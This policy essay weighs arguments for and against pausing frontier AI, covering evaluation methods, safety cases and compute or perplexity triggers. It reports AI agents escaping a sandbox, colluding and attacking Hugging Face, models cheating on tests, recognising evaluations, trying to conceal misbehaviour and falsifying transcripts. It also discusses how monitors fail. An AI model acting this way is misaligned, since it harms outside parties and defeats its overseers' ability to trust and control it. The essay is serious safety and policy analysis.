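Even someone who cares only about safety might oppose a pause, if researchers need stronger models to make progress on alignment. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Engineers almost never get a complicated system right the first time, so they build it, watch it fail and fix it. Belrose thought a pause would disrupt this cycle, because researchers could test their ideas only on models about as strong as GPT-4 or weaker, which developers could already align fairly well.

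Belrose argues that a pause would bring back the conditions alignment researchers faced before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose considers most of that work a failure and some of it harmful, because misleading ideas took hold and nobody had the experimental results to refute them.

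An exemption for safety research might not help much. Training language models on human feedback made them both better behaved and more useful, and Belrose concluded that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable". If that is right, officials will either block valuable safety work by applying the exemption strictly or let companies keep improving their models by applying it loosely. Belrose also expected the need for government approval to slow safety research.

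Belrose was optimistic about alignment partly because developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. During training, an algorithm calculates how to adjust each of those numbers to improve the model's score. Belrose argued that if a model were secretly planning to kill its users, this process would almost surely weaken the plan, because the plan would not improve the score.

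Commenters objected that planning does improve scores, and that a model good at long-term planning might seek power as a means to its other goals. They added that researchers could not reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training. Belrose agreed that the question was whether good behaviour would carry over to new situations, and thought the evidence from language models was encouraging.

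The evidence since then is less encouraging. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the website Freedom Bunker. These results show that the training methods Belrose praised still leave models that sometimes take unauthorised actions, though they don't show that a model was plotting against anyone. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face earlier that month.

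Those failures also weaken the argument because a pause now would leave researchers with models that misbehave in ways worth studying, whereas Belrose objected to leaving them with GPT-4. Amodei accepts something like Belrose's view of 2023 but still wants extra time in 2026 because of this difference.

The argument is weakest against a staged pause that permits safety work, since researchers would have the model that failed the test. But Alaga and Schuett would limit the data and computing power for that work, and a tight limit could prevent the experiments the pause was meant to allow. Under a moratorium, researchers could study existing models for decades but would never see how a stronger one fails. Belrose separately fears that better chips would make capability jump when a pause ended, and this concern also grows with the length of the halt.

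Belrose puts the burden of proof on those who want a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. Someone responding to Belrose's essay on LessWrong argued that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so AI should not get the same benefit of the doubt.

### The power to stop training

Anyone with the power to stop a dangerous training run could also stop a safe one to protect a favoured company or punish an enemy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's November essay discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker reports that he also thought companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules and keeping everyone else out.

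David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, objects to the threshold in a draft bill Anthropic has circulated in Congress, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model. Sacks puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that he thinks a startup that fine-tuned an open model of that size would presumably face all of the bill's rules.

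Amodei denies any such intention and says the regulation he has supported falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Anthropic's June framework partly supports this, because it applied only to companies with very large AI revenues or research budgets. The bill would exempt almost every startup if it keeps those conditions. Otherwise, Sacks is right to worry, since many existing models are already above the threshold.

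Either way, Congress could meet his objection by raising the number. Sacks wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection to compulsory testing is more fundamental. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares a proposed testing body to the DMV, the American office where drivers queue for licences. He predicts that models would wait in line for approval, and a rich company can withstand a longer wait than a poor one.

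A higher threshold would not solve the problem for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that users can train the safeguards out of them. Requiring safeguards that users can't remove would therefore, in effect, ban the release of open models above the threshold, while the makers of closed models could meet the standard and carry on. The fear of entrenchment thus counts more against a staged pause, which lets companies resume work if they can pass the tests, than against a moratorium, which stops the largest companies too.

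Opponents of a pause can point to a real case of officials abusing their power over an AI company. In Techdirt, Cathy Gellis describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a national security risk after it refused his demands about what Claude should be able to do. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation and permanently blocked it. The court had issued a preliminary injunction by late March, so judges can act fairly quickly, but only when the company can afford to sue.

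An official can also set a condition for resuming that nobody can meet. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It wanted Anthropic to fix a "jailbreak" in which Claude Fable would repair security holes in code and so reveal where they were. In *AI #173*, thezvi argued that this was impossible, because a model that can write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

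These cases support the critics' fears, but they also weaken the argument for leaving the law unchanged. Officials stopped Anthropic's models without a pause law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite legal scholars who consider this kind of improvised presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A law could at least state which dangers justify a halt, what evidence officials need and where a company can appeal.

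In June, Amodei addressed the fear of abuse by calling for the blocking power to cover only four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others), with protection against political favouritism. In November he proposed that officials follow a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Because outside evaluators would do the testing, an official who wanted to punish a company would need a bad test result or have to ignore a good one.

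The protection may be weaker than it sounds. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) includes national security in the November list of dangers. This ground is much vaguer than the original four, and it is the one Hegseth used. Hot Air, a blog hostile to Anthropic, also claims that the available evaluators come from the same movement as the company's founders. It offers little evidence that this has changed any result, but a law could address this concern by barring evaluators with financial ties to the companies they assess.

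Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from a similar distrust of Amodei but reaches a different conclusion. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. That is a reason not to let the companies run a pause, but someone who agreed with him could still support one run by a public agency.

The concern about government power is most serious for a worldwide halt. Belrose would reject a global pause even if governments could agree on one, fearing that the institutions needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. MIRI's treaty would monitor researchers and permit military strikes, possibly for decades. A national regulator that stopped a few companies for some months would need much less power, although a government might keep that power after it was no longer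 needed.

### Losing ground to rivals

In September, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". He feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Sacks said of the proposed testing body that "China's gonna win if we do this". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, thinks attempts at global AI governance keep people needlessly afraid, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

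The administration has not always acted on these views. Platformer also reports that Trump quietly revived government review of powerful models before release, an idea his officials had mocked. The Commerce Department's June order stopped an American company's best models while Chinese developers carried on. So the administration will accept some delay when it sees an immediate security risk, but it objects to a general slowdown, especially one that Congress or an international body might control.

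Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown either. He told the laboratories to police themselves without seeking permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks made the same point in September. No law prevents a company from stopping if it thinks its next model is dangerous.

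Companies do have their own reasons to be careful. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, acknowledges that a catastrophic failure would ruin a developer's reputation and bring on regulation, but argues that market incentives are not enough. A careful company that stops alone may also let a careless one take the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes this as an objection to pauses generally, because the companies most likely to obey are the ones that care most about safety. This is a good argument against weakly enforced pauses, but it also undermines Zuckerberg's alternative, which imposes no requirements on any company.

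Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Chinese companies kept working at full speed, a three-month American halt would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and a year's halt would use up all of it. Amodei replies, in thezvi's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That might justify a short staged pause, but it can't justify an indefinite American moratorium.

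A national threshold stops the leader first. An American company that reached it would have to wait while a Chinese company just below it kept training. A shared threshold would remove that disadvantage if both governments enforced it, and so would MIRI's moratorium, which would bind both the United States and China. Trump's objection therefore counts against stopping alone for any length of time, but an opponent of a joint halt has to show that China would refuse it or cheat.

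## Can tests show when to stop and when to resume?

A staged pause relies on tests to decide when to stop training and when to resume it, and the decision to resume is harder. Testers only have to find a dangerous capability to start a pause. In the invented case of Alder, five break-ins in twenty attempts were enough. Before training resumes, they need good reason to think that nothing terrible will happen when it does, and no number of uneventful tests can prove that. A model that fails a task may have had poor tools or too little time.

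In September 2026, OpenAI's internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release, was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The company cancelled the release, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The decision followed fairly easily from the test results.

The other case involved a model that OpenAI had trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using the model, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The new tests should catch those failures if they recur, but they may miss kinds of failure that staff did not see.

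### What testers do

Most large developers already promise some testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that call for testing models during training and both before and after deployment, and for trying to bring out their full abilities in those tests. A staged pause would require more testing, with more of it done by people the company doesn't employ.

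During training, developers can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If a result is bad, they can stop the run before the model becomes more dangerous. A good result applies only to the checkpoint tested, since the next one may be able to do more.

Elicitation means trying to draw out everything a model can do. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. METR could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Elicitation establishes a minimum for what the model can do, and the result depends heavily on how hard the testers push. The agents that drove July's attack on Hugging Face were using an exceptional amount of reasoning effort, so a shorter test might have found much less.

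Red teams test safeguards by attacking them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their environment or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A successful attack reveals a hole that engineers can close, but a failed one is weaker evidence because the red team may have missed flaws. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, the isolated environment where agents work, before the July attack, yet the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws.

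Outside testers have less reason than the company to want a model to pass, but they depend on the company for access. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

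Embedded evaluators can look at how the company trained a model as well as what the model does. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.
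- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This work could show whether training rewarded deception, which is very hard to learn from a finished model. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which a regulator considering a restart would surely want to know. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

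### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it would take a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task forbade. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways, depending on what it did with those attempts. Suppose a law required a pause once a model's horizon reached 24 hours:

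| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval | Would the pause start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The law would also have to specify which part of the interval counts. Under METR's usual rule, the upper end is 40 hours, so a cautious regulator could order a pause even though the estimate is 11.3 hours. If the cheating is left out, the lower end is 13 hours, so a regulator who wanted to be nearly certain would not order a pause, even though the estimate is 71 hours.

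Each way of counting cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure gives a model that took a shortcut the same score as one that couldn't do the work, though the first might have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill it may not have, although for a pause meant to prevent hacking, breaking the test may be exactly the skill that matters. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide.

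METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement seems sensible, but it would be an awkward basis for a legal order, since some of the evidence came from the company that would have to pause. Legislators could fix the scoring rule in advance to stop a company from choosing the convenient number afterwards, but this wouldn't make the number more accurate.

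### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well because it recognises the test is harder to catch than one that cheats, since cheating leaves a record that testers can find. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

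A small amount of arithmetic shows why this matters for ending a pause. Suppose a model would misbehave in one of every ten real tasks but always behaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 percent of tests. It would then misbehave in only 0.1 percent of test runs, and the chance that 300 runs would find nothing is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74 percent

The regulator would probably see a perfect record from a model that misbehaves in a tenth of its real work.

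METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This seems hard to write into a condition for resuming training. Fewer failures could mean that the safety work had succeeded or that the model had become better at hiding them, and METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't determine which. Investigators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

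Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. During the July incident, most of the agents already had the right answer to their exercise, but their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. They kept hacking to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include.

Results also depend heavily on the test conditions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A regulator who saw only one rate could easily make the wrong decision, because the lower rate is relevant to ChatGPT's customers, while the higher one is more relevant to a research team running the model without those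 protections.

Developers can catch some hidden intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, as long as the model keeps writing them down. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because punishing a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide that reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's September guidelines for safer training would also prevent automated graders from seeing the reasoning. Under the guidelines, developers would track whether models recognise tests and would set "blocking thresholds", presumably levels at which work must stop.

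Monitoring may be getting less reliable as it becomes more necessary. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as its models become more capable. If a pause ended because monitors could read one model's reasoning, developers would then train another model whose reasoning might be harder to read.

### When the test causes the harm

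To find out the most a model can do, testers have to let it try, often with some safeguards switched off. In July 2026 OpenAI was doing this with ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, running several models with fewer protections than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided the work among themselves. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents broke into dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a breach.

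Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. Many had impossible exercises and looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Testing one agent at a time could have missed the danger, since the agents achieved things together that they could not have alone. Some agents also refused to join and called the attack unethical in their written reasoning. A tester who happened to sample those agents would have formed a much better opinion of the model.

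The attack is a problem for any narrow pause. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on releases would not have prevented the attack. A halt to pretraining probably wouldn't have either, because OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the model. By July, halting reinforcement learning would have been too late, because the model already existed and the attack happened while OpenAI was evaluating it.

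A staged pause can't ban testing, because it relies on tests to decide when training can resume, but it could set safety conditions for those tests. OpenAI had software that monitored chains of thought in many of its training runs, but didn't run it on these evaluations. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is slightly flattering, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Still, running the existing monitors on the company's riskiest tests would have been an obvious precaution.

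OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a new system can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access. This is much safer, but the company learns less about what the models would do with access.

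The events before the attack also show how a restart can go wrong. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The people who dealt with it blocked a known security hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but did not know the significance of the messages. When the evaluations resumed, the models were just as inclined to look for other faults, and by 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

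A regulator would therefore want to know what caused a failure before allowing work to resume. The Decoder reports that METR thinks outside investigators should find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI halted training and evaluation for 11 days after another escape in September.

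The July investigation was much smaller, with three investigators spending six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. They had so many transcripts to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI has since recommended keeping such records in storage that nobody can alter, which would be a sensible requirement for any evidence used to end a pause.

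### Safety cases as a condition for resuming

Since tests can't prove a model harmless, a regulator could ask the developer to argue in a safety case that its precautions are sufficient. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries. These safety cases usually support a decision to put a system into service, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to developing a model. A staged pause needs a safety case that covers development, because the decision is whether to continue training.

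Testers can check some of the claims in a safety case directly. For instance, they can stage an escape attempt and see whether the alarm goes off, which is easier than proving that the model would never try to escape.

OpenAI proposed this approach for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. Before a frontier run, the team would write a safety case covering alignment, containment and monitoring. Several senior people would review it, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that managers would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and that training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

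The company had already used a similar condition informally. In August, OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it ran smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It also said it had introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before more staff could use the model. Its November policy requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

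Using small runs to approve a large one assumes that the larger model will behave much like the smaller ones. OpenAI doubts that this is always true. In its September proposal, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that new complexity at each level of capability makes them hard to develop to the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

Several layers of protection also provide less safety than they seem to if the same thing can defeat them all. Suppose that the model's alignment, the sandbox and the monitor would each fail in 5 percent of dangerous situations. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 times:

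0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125 percent

If all three safeguards failed in the same situations, the figure would be the full 5 percent. In July the models misbehaved, the sandbox failed and the monitor wasn't running. A capable model might link the failures even more closely, because if it wanted to escape, it would also have a reason to deceive the monitor.

Apollo's work at OpenAI shows how much of a safety case can depend on one claim. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests fail to bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because clean test results and an absence of known attempts are weak evidence if monitors can't detect subversion. If models' reasoning keeps getting harder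 to monitor, those two claims will weaken too, even if nobody ever catches a model misbehaving.

It also matters who judges the argument. Under OpenAI's proposal, the reviewers would all work for the company, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. thezvi thinks full adoption would be "miles ahead" of present practice but isn't sure it would be enough. A regulator would be more independent but would need a standard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's earlier proposal for federal regulation for being vaguest about measurement methods, thresholds and the bodies that would assess models, even though everything else in the proposal depended on them.

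### What weak tests mean for each position

A moratorium can start without a test result, but unreliable tests are a good reason to prefer it overall only if it can also end without relying on the same tests. Much of the alignment record that Scher and colleagues would require before lifting the halt would presumably come from testing models weaker than the ones people wanted to build. If experts can't trust a good result for the model they tested, they should trust it even less as a guide to a much stronger model.

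Supporters of a moratorium could avoid this difficulty if decades of research produced a theory that explained why a system was safe, so that nobody had to infer safety from good behaviour. Alignment researchers don't have such a theory yet. Some supporters would accept a permanent halt, which would need no test for when to resume. The others need better tests almost as much as supporters of a staged pause do.

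For a staged pause, it makes sense to set the trigger low and treat an unclear result as a reason to stop. This would lead to false alarms. A 24-hour trigger, for example, might have started a pause over GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR did not think the model was especially advanced. To resume, the developer would have to provide the evidence, and uncertainty would count against resuming. Alaga and Schuett's idea of a stricter standard for resuming fits this approach well, but a standard strict enough to rule out hidden misbehaviour might be impossible for any company to meet.

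These problems matter less for a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model in its research, because the wait begins whether or not a test finds anything. Amodei's 60 to 90 days might also be long enough for the kind of investigation METR describes. The problems matter much more for AI Futures Project's monthly limit on risk, since the assessors would base their estimates largely on the same tests.

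Opponents of any pause can fairly object to stopping a company's work because of a measurement that changes from 11 to 270 hours depending on the scoring rule. They can also point out that OpenAI discovered some of its long-running model's failures only by using the model. But companies can learn about danger this way only if they recognise it when it appears and respond to it. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests six weeks after its own staff had seen the first signs.

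## Which measurement should trigger a pause?

Supporters of a moratorium object that even a reliable test can come too late, because by then someone has already trained the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that other governments may never be sure the developer has deleted every copy, because software is easy to copy and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. A few chips are enough to run a remaining copy, although training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000.

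It would therefore help if a trigger gave its answer before training began. It should also track danger, and outsiders should be able to check it. No measurement does well on all three:

| Trigger | Known before training? | Tracks danger? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, from chips and records |
| Capability index | No, only a forecast | General ability, not danger | With access to the model |
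| Perplexity | Roughly, from smaller runs | Only what pretraining adds | With shared test data |
| Dangerous-capability test | No | Directly, for the dangers it covers | With access to the model |

### Training compute

A developer can estimate a run's compute from the model's design. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads in training, each weight takes part in about six operations, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. An invented model with 500 billion weights that reads 20 trillion tokens would need:

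6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An inspector who knows nothing about the design can start from the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, the total is:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A company that wanted to understate its compute would have to make both calculations agree.

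Legislators favor compute thresholds for this reason. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

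Neither law requires a pause when a model crosses its threshold. The European Commission can separately decide to restrict or withdraw a model, but this power applies to the market rather than to training. A threshold that only creates duties can be crude, because the developer of a harmless model above it just has to do some paperwork and testing. A threshold for a ban has to be more precise. If David Sacks is right that today's leading models used about 10²⁷ FLOP, a ban at the European threshold would have stopped each of them after about 1 percent of its training.

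Compute still has the advantage of covering dangers that testers haven't thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues also like it because it allows intervention before uncontrollable capabilities emerge. They considered adding other hardware measurements, such as the speed at which chips share data, but thought them too complicated and variable to trigger a pause.

A regulator could also limit how many chips each owner may have, which *AI Breakout Time, a Mechanism for an Enforceable AI Pause* lists as a possible threshold. Chips are easy to count, but 10,000 of them running for a year do as much work as 40,000 running for three months, so a company could stay under the limit and still do the same training by taking longer.

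### How fast a compute line goes out of date

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The low figure matches a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months allows anything from about 1.8 to 5.3. The factor of 6 in this table is simply a value between Barnett's extremes:

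| Yearly fall in compute needed | What takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, in one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that would just reach California's line today could be built two years from now with barely enough compute to reach Europe's. If a legislator planned for a factor of 3 and the true factor was 60, the line would be 400 times too high after two years. Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

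Regulators can lower the compute threshold, and under the AI Act the European Commission can change the Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use a broad set of capability tests to decide how far to lower it. For example, if the best model so far took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a new one matched it with 4 × 10²⁵, the threshold would fall by 60 percent. But the regulator would learn of the improvement only after a company had used it, which is a good reason for the large safety margin that Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend.

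Counting the compute for one training run also misses some sources of capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, which can pass on much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The small model may stay below the threshold unless the law also counts the larger one's compute. A model can also do better if its user lets it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. Barnett thinks governments might then have to monitor how people run models as well as how companies train them. But if producing dangerous results took enough chips, it might be possible only in large data centres that inspectors were already watching.

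### Capability indices

A capability index avoids the problem of improving algorithms because it measures what the model can do, however little compute its developer used. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which AI Futures Project suggested for adjusting its limits, gives each model an ability score *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It fits these numbers so that a model's expected result on a benchmark is:

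1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Relating ability to difficulty in this way puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, which can still be used when old benchmarks become too easy.

Unlike a hacking test, which is too narrow, the index is too broad to be a good trigger. A model that was excellent at breaking into networks but mediocre at everything else could score lower than a harmless model with good all-round skills. Regulators also could not measure the index until training had produced at least one checkpoint.

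METR's time horizon is closer to measuring one particular danger, the automation of AI research. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, proposes a halt when a model's 50 percent horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. According to the post, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement is too permissive, relies on indicators nobody can measure and leaves the company a way around it.

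A two-month limit is about 330 hours of full-time work. METR already struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol with tasks that take people a day at most, so it would need much longer tasks before anyone could enforce that limit fairly.

### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity. He made the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text that it did not see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N:

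log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) ÷ *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number. Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models and described what they could do at each level:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Converse fluently |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
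| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects it to be transformative |

The perplexities are low partly because the text is OpenAI's own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not pass a first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He thinks this is urgent because models may soon, conceivably as early as 2027, find many fundamental improvements to pretraining, and alignment research is unlikely to keep up. But he specified neither the first limit nor a starting date (*OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, The Straits Times).

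Before training, perplexity is more useful than a capability test because developers can forecast it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final score on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company could therefore estimate beforehand whether a planned run would cross the limit, and check its progress during the run. The limit would also remain effective if pretraining algorithms improved, because the improvements would lower perplexity.

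A perplexity limit mainly misses improvements made after pretraining. thezvi notices that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to models that reason before answering. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

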